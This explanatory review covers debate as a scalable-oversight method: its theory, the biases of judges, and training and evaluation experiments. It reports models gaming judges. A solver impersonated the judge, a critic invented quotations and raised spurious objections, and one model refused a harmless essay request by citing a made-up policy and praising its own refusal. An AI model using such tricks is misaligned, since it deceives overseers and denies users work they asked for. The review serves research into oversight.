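Alice and Bob might agree on what abortion law says, what the procedure involves and when a fetus can survive outside the womb, and still disagree about whether the fetus has a moral claim that outweighs the woman's. A judge who decides that point is applying their own values. The mathematical models of debate leave out this difficulty because they define the human judge's answers to the simplest questions as correct. Two judges with opposite values could each watch a perfectly played debate and name different winners, and each would learn at most what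 follows from the facts and their own values. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar objection to later experiments, telling Quanta Magazine that the questions used in them had clearly right or wrong answers.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

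Debate can fail even on a question with a definite answer if Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running many debates between people. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can find the false one.

Suppose Alice presents a statistical analysis with 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a 0.5% chance of picking the wrong one. Otherwise, the judge finds that the challenged step is sound and Alice wins. If the judge instead rejected every long argument that Bob said contained an error he couldn't locate, Bob could defeat correct arguments by making the same claim about them.

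In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras answered with doubly-efficient debate. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises it, the method guarantees that the honest debater needs only polynomial computation and that a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. However, debaters must write out the entire argument in steps a person could judge. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works before Bob made any objection, and few arguments about public policy are laid out that completely.

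Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the shorter format but changed Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. Bob no longer has to find the error. In the example, he can give each of the 200 steps a probability of 99.5%, which is exactly right given what either of them knows, so Alice has no estimate to challenge. Those probabilities are also compatible with there always being one error, which is enough to invalidate her conclusion.

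Alice would have the same trouble with a correct 200-step argument. To win, she needs a stable argument, one in which small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The designers accept that some true claims will lose because no stable argument for them exists. The 2026 revision also corrects an error that the original definition of stability caused in the paper's main theorem.

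*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems more simply. Suppose the judge would accept a claim if more than half of the papers in a field were sound and supported it, and Alice lists two thirds of the papers as doing so. If in fact no more than half do, at least one sixth of all the papers are on her list wrongly. That is at least a quarter of her list (1/6 ÷ 2/3), so Bob has at least a 25% chance of exposing her by checking one listed paper at random. With ten independent attempts, his chance is at least about 94%.

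If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under this protocol, he only has to show that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, and she loses.

For arguments with several layers, Li and colleagues describe sensitivity by a number ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example and 99 for an argument that needs all of 99 sub-claims to be true. If the debate goes down d layers, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least

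1/ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three layers, that is 1 in 64. About 190 debates would catch Alice with 95% probability, whereas checking everything would mean examining 99³, or 970,299, sub-claims. Honesty is the best strategy here on every question and against any opponent, while prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can obtain only human judgements and no information about how people reach them.

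This suits well-established facts, which usually rest on many independent findings. It helps less where a field is almost evenly split, because an argument from a bare majority loses.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate using reinforcement learning. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started from the same small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and stronger models checked the final sub-claims. They trained the estimator to lower its Brier score and rewarded the prover for finding the estimator's mistakes and reaching correct answers.

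| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities are well calibrated | Its Brier score fluctuated without lasting improvement |
| Sub-claims bear on the claim above them | They drifted away from it |
| The prover learns to exploit the estimator's errors | Its reward stayed near or below zero, and training barely changed it |
| The final checks are reliable | They were noisy, so rewards had little to do with correctness |

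Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not carry over to this kind of training, and that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. Their evidence is too thin to support this, because the prover hardly changed in training, which means it learned very little rather than learning a bad strategy. Guan and Hou list small models, short debates and weak supervision of the sub-claims as likely causes, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that a model may not learn the behaviour a theorem describes, even when the theorem is correct. Larger training runs, such as the one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, are better evidence of what debate training can do.

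### Judges who make the same mistakes

Bob may find the false step and still lose because, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might already believe a falsehood when the debate begins, or might rate an argument by whether they like its conclusion. *Cognitive Science*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, lists further sources of error, including limited attention and moral blind spots.

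Debaters trained to win can learn to exploit any consistent bias in a judge. For this reason, some people object that training models to be convincing trains them to deceive. Irving and colleagues reply that rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would be worse, since the two could then agree on a lie. Their proposal instead rewards Bob for exposing what Alice is doing, which again works only if the judge can see it.

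Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote among several judges. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of seven is right 87% of the time. If all seven make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Adding judges can even lower accuracy on established facts that many people deny. If a popular misconception means that each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven independent judges is right 29% of the time.

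Voudouris, Witte and Akata took up juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), where "judge hacking" means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which includes early tests of juries, describes four design questions they raised:

- whether jurors' stated confidence is accurate enough to use as a weight for their votes
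- how much jurors should differ from one another
- whether they should discuss the case before voting
- whether people and models should sit together

Voudouris and colleagues also predicted that majority voting would preserve errors that jurors share. Copies of one model are a poor jury for that reason. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2% when it voted five times instead of once.

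A diverse jury makes it harder for a debater to win by appealing to one bias. On abortion, a jury drawn from both sides could catch one-sided factual claims, but its vote on the moral question would still reflect who was on it.

### The cost of human judgement

Training a model takes many thousands of verdicts, and few people have time to read that many debates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little a judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the debate together, that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

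The number is surprisingly small because Bob does the searching. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, then its result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps,

bits read ≤ log₂(s) + 3

A million steps require about 23 bits, and two million require 24. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits required grows this slowly with the length of the question.

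The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and steps simple enough for a circuit to check. It is still unknown whether the judge's workload stays low with realistic debaters, or when steps call for human judgement. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, since a scientist might need a day to answer "Is this study sound?", even though the answer is a single bit.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested letting a reward model trained on human verdicts decide most debates, so that people would judge fewer of them. Developers would then have to worry about the model's errors as well as the human judges'.

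### What a safety argument would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketched one based on debate in 2025, and UK AISI's *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate* summarises what it would take. Debate would have to come with three other things before developers could conclude that training rewards the behaviour they want:

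- **Exploration guarantees:** evidence that the model isn't avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward, since training can't reinforce what a model never tries.
- **A solution to obfuscated arguments:** a protocol under which a debater can't win with a false argument that is too hard to refute.
- **Good human input:** judgements accurate enough to train on. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* calls systematic human error a weak point of the plan and considers changes to the protocol that would partly reduce it.

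Developers would also have to keep training the model while people use it, to correct bad behaviour as it appears. Even then, Buhl and colleagues limit the argument to low-stakes uses, where no single mistake does serious harm. One wrong answer about a contested claim usually does no serious harm. But training can correct a mistake only after someone notices it, and if models are giving the wrong answer about the origin of COVID-19, nobody can yet tell.

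## Training models by debate

A model trained against a fixed judge has many thousands of chances to find the judge's errors. Debate is meant to make those errors less harmful by rewarding a second model for exposing mistakes the judge would otherwise miss. Researchers have tested this on mathematics, code, puzzles and reading comprehension. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on contested claims.

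### One training run, step by step

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the model it judged. The researchers kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to measure its effects.

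One model plays both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution:

1. Alice reads a problem, reasons in text that neither Bob nor the judge can see, and writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the visible solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the exchange and votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times, and the votes can differ.
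4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If she wins six votes of eight, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write solutions that earn Alice a high reward and critiques that earn Bob one.

The last step requires several attempts to compare, so the software picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and has the model write several versions of that turn. Because the choice is random, about half of each batch trains Alice and half trains Bob.

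The private reasoning can be long, but Bob's critique is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he loses reward for exceeding the limit. In a longer variant, Alice also writes a rebuttal before the judge votes, and the rebuttal earns the same reward as her solution.

After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind team compares Bob to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible, whatever the facts. Bob may lie, as long as his pressure improves Alice's solutions.

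### A small gain in accuracy and a more stable judge

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. In the other, a program checked her final answer against the correct one. Training with this check gives a rough idea of the best result to expect.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
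|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

The answer checker beat the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points before rounding. Debate beat the judge alone by 2.11 points, about 45% of that gap.

After the peak, with the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well its verdicts matched the correct answers, fell steadily. With debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

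Developers would need correct answers to know when to stop the judge-only run at its 72.6% peak. If they had enough of them, they could use an answer checker instead of a judge. Without them, developers can see only the reward, which may be highest when the model is fooling the judge most. A method that stays near its peak accuracy is therefore more useful than one that peaks two points higher and then declines.

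Part of the delay in reward hacking may be due to slower learning rather than to Bob. To keep training with two players stable, Kenton and colleagues made each adjustment to the model a quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. The 77.3% figure also comes from a single run.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice fooled it sooner when it judged alone. A critique raised her accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further, almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a critique. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge. It helped here even though Bob invented quotations and Alice accused him in capital letters.

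Instructions to behave well or badly had little lasting effect. Bob's default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because conceding helps Alice and lowers his reward. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Asking debaters to be fair is therefore not enough, and a developer who wants fairness would have to reward it.

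### Critics who win without being right

In preliminary experiments without word limits, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge treated length as a sign of quality. Alice then lost whether or not her solution was correct, so she had little to learn from and her accuracy collapsed.

Word limits prevented the collapse, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Bob still used bold type and capitals and called ordinary solutions catastrophically flawed. He also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The limits also make subtle errors harder to point out, because explaining one can take more than 150 words. This would also apply to a subtle error in a study of where COVID-19 began.

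A critic that knows the correct answer may also fail to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to judge Alice's solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge tended to stick with its initial verdict.

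Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment around the same time, using easier mathematics problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model could already solve most of them, which is probably why Wells and colleagues limited how much it could write. Alice's solutions became more accurate during training, but Bob learned to win with spurious objections.

Alice's solutions can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because training compares her solutions with one another. Suppose a correct solution would win all eight votes and a wrong one four, and Bob's bluster reduces these to four and one. The correct solution still earns more, so Alice still learns to prefer it, but the judge now rejects it half the time. Training of this kind could improve a chatbot's answers while leaving the debates useless to someone who wants to know which side is right.

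Bob also benefits from speaking last. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, both debaters write each round's speech at the same time, because earlier work had found that taking turns can favour the second speaker. A critic has to go second because it needs a solution to criticise.

### How much the replies contribute

An early training experiment found little sign that debate works the way it is supposed to, by letting each side refute the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model could read the story, and each defended an assigned answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the passages of the story that they quoted.

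In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each turn. Software played out the rest of the debate after each one, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct, but the judge was right 4 percentage points more often after the debaters' training than before it. When the researchers trained consultants, who argue without an opponent, the judge became no more accurate.

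Several versions of consultancy help to show where debate's advantage came from. The figures are averages over models at different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides, without any replies, accounted for seven of the nine points between the first row and the last. Single-round debates, in which nobody could reply, also led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. The debaters may have been bad at refutation, or the judge may have ignored it.

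After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o, which had played no part in their training. This was much less true of consultants, who seem to have learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

### Picking the best of many speeches

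Training with debate is expensive, so some researchers imitate its effects by generating many speeches and selecting the ones the judge rates highest. The research group Arcadia Alignment did this in 2026 for 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. For each problem, models wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each problem took more than 50,000 texts and cost about $500.

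Write J(a, c) for the probability the judge gives to solution a being correct after reading critique c. The ideal debate would select the solution that does best against its strongest critique:

choose a to maximise [the lowest J(a, c) over all critiques c]

Suppose the judge alone rates one solution at 0.9 and another at 0.8, but the best critiques lower these ratings to 0.3 and 0.7. The critiques change the winner from the first solution to the second. The researchers could vary how strongly they optimized Alice and Bob to win by sampling fewer or more speeches for each side.

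On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest on its own reduced accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this effect. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on programming and puzzles but worsened them on formal proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better than debate.

Selecting the most effective critiques, however, made almost no difference compared with taking ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments, in which an untrained critic did no better than no critic. One possible explanation, which Arcadia Alignment also raises, is that the solver had not been pushed hard enough, since an ordinary critic may be sufficient until the solver has learned how to get past it. In training, a trick learned on one problem can also spread to others, which selection can't show. The critics in this experiment could not reason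 privately before they wrote, and they often raised two or three false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge less likely to accept any of them.

### Errors that model judges make consistently

Taking eight votes does not correct a mistake that the judge makes every time, and training can teach a model to trigger it. Researchers have found several such errors:

- **Order:** a judge comparing two answers may favour one because of where it appears. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes this as one of the most studied biases. Judging each pair in both orders makes it visible.
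- **Length:** judges may prefer a wordier answer with the same meaning. Among the judges in *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which assess answers about images as well as text, this bias was stronger than the one towards a particular position.
- **Style:** *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a style bias of between 0.10 and 0.76 before any correction, which could put models that use less formatting at a disadvantage. Its size estimates for length bias also differed between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's.
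- **The judge's own writing:** *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favour their own outputs, more so when these are long or when the judge recognises them.

Judges may also favour models from their own family. This is harder to establish, because that family's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that still found a preference after adjusting for answer quality.

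When two copies of one model debate, a judge's preference for that model's style or family should favour neither side. The judge's preferences about order and length can still decide the result, because one debater, Bob, speaks last and can write more.

Better judges are harder to fool, but larger judges are not always better. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics without a critic, pairing them with judges from several model families. With a judge of 1 billion parameters, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, accuracy ended where it began, and the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 47% to 58%. Even that judge accepted a solution whose only error was in the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of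 41.

Judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training were less deeply fooled during it. Wang had only 12 pairings of model and judge, too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of its advantage over the model. Three judges of similar size from different model families also ended up accepting very different numbers of wrong answers.

### Making the judge answer first

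A judge that reads a solution tends to assess whether it looks right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model solve school mathematics problems, judge its own answers, and train on the ones it accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The damage depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with:

share accepted − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

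The gap can therefore be at most 1 − accuracy. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time and the gap was only about 9 points.

Obvious remedies did not help much. A panel of three judges from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When the judge was told to recalculate the answer and reject it if unsure, it still accepted 71.9%. But when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the model's solution throughout.

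A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved 93% of the problems, so its rate of wrongly accepted answers should have been at most 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, so the judge had not been working independently when told to recalculate. In a further experiment, Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, then based the training reward on a comparison of the two answers. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

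The method needs a final answer that software can match and a judge that can solve the problem. On programming problems, it helped larger judges but made a very small one worse because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method is therefore of limited use for the purpose of debate, which is to supervise models that know more than their judges.

On a contested claim, the answer that the judge writes down first is its own opinion. If its answer about the cause of global warming is correct, rewarding agreement with it does no harm. If its answer is that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the trained model will learn to give that answer, whatever Alice argues. On abortion, the model will learn the judge's values. The judge would be much harder to manipulate, but only because arguments could no longer affect its verdict.

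### Judges that reason before they score

Most of these experiments use tasks with a correct answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models without debate on ordinary user requests, many of which have no correct answer. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to score answers from 0 to 9, treated those scores as the ground truth, and trained smaller judges to predict them.

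Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Models trained with the immediate judges eventually got almost perfect scores from their own judge but poor ones from the large model. A bigger judge only delayed this. Models trained with the reasoning judges also earned high scores from the large model, which looked like a success.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, saying that a policy prohibited it. It then made up the policy, wrote a marker suggesting that its answer had ended, and added an assessment that praised the refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 or so outputs they inspected. The large model still gave high scores when its instructions included rules against such tricks.

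The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On a public test of creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred a small Llama model trained this way to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A person would immediately notice that the model had not written the essay.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from DeepMind, suggests extending debate to tasks without a checkable answer by using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, to show whether debate is working. But Liu and colleagues found that a stronger judge can fall for the same tricks as a weaker one, which is a problem for this plan. A critic might well have pointed out that the model had refused a harmless request, but nobody has run the experiment with a critic.

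### What training on contested claims would involve

The nearest existing work tests debate on disputed claims without training the debaters. For instance, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses factual claims about science and technology, and only prompts its models. Some training methods called "debate" would not transfer to disputed claims. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a model to choose between conflicting answers, but its reward for solving a problem is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the correct answer must be known.

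For established facts that many people deny, developers could copy the DeepMind design. They could have models debate claims about climate or vaccines, keep the scientific findings out of the reward, and use those findings to check whether the judge's verdicts were becoming more or less accurate. This check would show if the judge had absorbed a popular misconception.

Verdicts on the origin of COVID-19 can't be checked against a known answer. Developers could train models on questions with known answers and hope that honesty carries over, but dishonest tricks may carry over more easily. Kenton and colleagues found that training with rewards from a judge transferred better to new problems than training with rewards from an answer checker. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas a piece of mathematics helps with only some. For example, a debater's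 trick of posing as the judge could work as well in a debate about a virus as in one about geometry.

On a question of values, the reward can teach a debater to take the judge's side. Suppose the judge votes six to two in favour of abortion rights, whatever Alice argues and however Bob objects. Alice then earns 0.75 for defending abortion rights and 0.25 for opposing them, so training pushes her towards the judge's position.

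## Tests of debate on questions with a known answer

Training changes the debaters, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the debate itself. A simpler experiment leaves the models unchanged and compares how often a judge is right with and without reading a debate. Researchers have run such tests since 2022, mostly with questions about short stories, and the results depend heavily on what the judge can see.

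### Two early experiments without a gain

The first tests used people as writers and judges. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) took its questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Fourteen hired writers argued for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, and picked one to three supporting snippets from the passage. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They saw the passage alone, the passage and the snippets, or the passage, the snippets and the arguments.

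Workers did best with the story and the snippets. Adding the arguments didn't help, and a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

Those arguments did not respond to each other, which might have been the problem. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added counter-arguments by professional writers. Judges now had up to five minutes for each decision and could decline to answer. They were right about 75% of the time without arguments and 72% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both experiments the judges could look through the story themselves, which left the debaters less to contribute.

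### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions from the same collection but didn't let the judge read the story at all. Most of the participants were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The debaters had the full text and could reveal short quotes from it, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate.

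To reward honest statements of confidence, the researchers scored each judge with

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who reaches 80% on the correct answer after two extra rounds scores −0.42. One who stops at once and says "50-50" scores −1.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In a consultancy, a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. Judges in consultancies would have scored better by declaring 50-50 at the start, because they were often confident when they were wrong. Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

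Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, and judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). This made consultancy easy to judge, so the result is weak evidence about how debate would compare with consultancy if models became more persuasive.

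In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the debaters more persuasive by selecting their best speeches. Each debater was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 versions of each speech and used the one that the same model, standing in for the judge, rated most convincing. The judges were another copy of GPT-4-Turbo and 21 people.

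| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | Not tested |

With debate, the model judge was 75.6% accurate, which closed about 62% of the gap between guessing (48%) and reading the story (92.5%). Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the honest side improved more than the dishonest one, but they became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

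### What the checked quotes contributed

Khan and colleagues used a simple program to check quotes. It ignored punctuation and capitalization, searched the story for the exact words, and labelled the quote verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotes, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones too.

Compared with giving judges both quotes and arguments, accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotes and rose well above that level when they removed the arguments instead. The snippets in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues had a similar effect. In both cases, passages from the story helped judges more than the writers' or debaters' arguments about them.

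Much of the gain in these experiments therefore seems to come from finding evidence. Each debater searches a text the judge can't read and quotes the passages that help its side, so the judge sees evidence for both answers. In debates that human judges got wrong, the most common fault was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that if quotes weren't checked against the text, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

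Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines is in a similar position to these judges, since few people have read the trials. But the experiments used one short story at a time, which contained all the relevant evidence, whereas the literature on a disputed scientific question may run to thousands of papers.

### When the judge can see everything

If debate helped only by retrieving evidence, it would add little when the judge already had all the information. Khan and colleagues tested debate under this condition on ten sets of questions, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. On nine of them, the judge did worse after a debate than a single model did by answering directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. GPT-4 debaters also did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2.

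Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison at Google DeepMind. They used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. Gemini Pro 1.5 supplied the debaters, and four models served as judges. Where the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters had, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Even then, judges did better still when they could read the text themselves. On written questions with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

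| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly higher |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

The two middle rows are the most relevant to supervising stronger models, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates. If so, a model trained to judge debates might benefit more from them.

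### How forced advocacy weakens consultancy

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but this result is less impressive because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time by design. A judge who always believed it would be right only 50% of the time. Developers would rarely use a model that way. When Gemini Pro 1.5 could choose which answer to argue for, it picked the right one on 84% of the written questions where no information was hidden, so a judge who always believed it would have been right equally often.

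Kenton and colleagues also tested "open" versions, in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argues for the answer it would choose itself. On questions with a hidden text, judges were at least as accurate overall with open consultancy as with open debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, while weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

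Two judges can have the same overall accuracy even if one catches many more wrong answers, and that difference matters for training. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who accepts every answer is right 84 times and catches none of the 16 errors. If an opponent's objections lead the judge to accept 90% of the right answers and reject half of the wrong ones, the judge is still right about 84 times but catches eight errors. The actual results were broadly similar. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether or not it was right. In open debate, they accepted slightly fewer right answers and rejected many more wrong ones.

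### Five pairs of models

More recent models gave a clearer result on tasks with no hidden information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A stronger model wrote a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. After further speeches from both, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, the solver defended its own solution unopposed. Neither setup required a model to argue for an assigned answer.

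The third column shows how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had done some checking of its own, such as working through an example.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
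| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed a real gain of less than about three to five points. In the first three pairings, the judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. Their false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

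The larger Qwen pairing's gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to be suspicious of the solver's defence, which had led it to reject correct solutions in consultancy. Extra computing doesn't seem to explain the gain, since this judge still did worse with a second independent consultant than with debate.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

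The researchers explain the pattern by two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critique instead of summarising it as testimony.

To test the first condition, they compared the critic's macro-F1 with the judge's when the judge saw only the solution. The critic scored clearly higher in the three pairings that gained. In the other two it scored no higher, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. A more obvious measure, how much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them, didn't predict which pairings gained, because it was positive in all five.

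Giving the larger Qwen pairing a judge as strong as the critic raised macro-F1 after consultancy from 0.69 to 0.81, while macro-F1 after debate stayed at about 0.83 or 0.84. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3, which supports the explanation that debate had been making up for the weaker judge's lack of ability.

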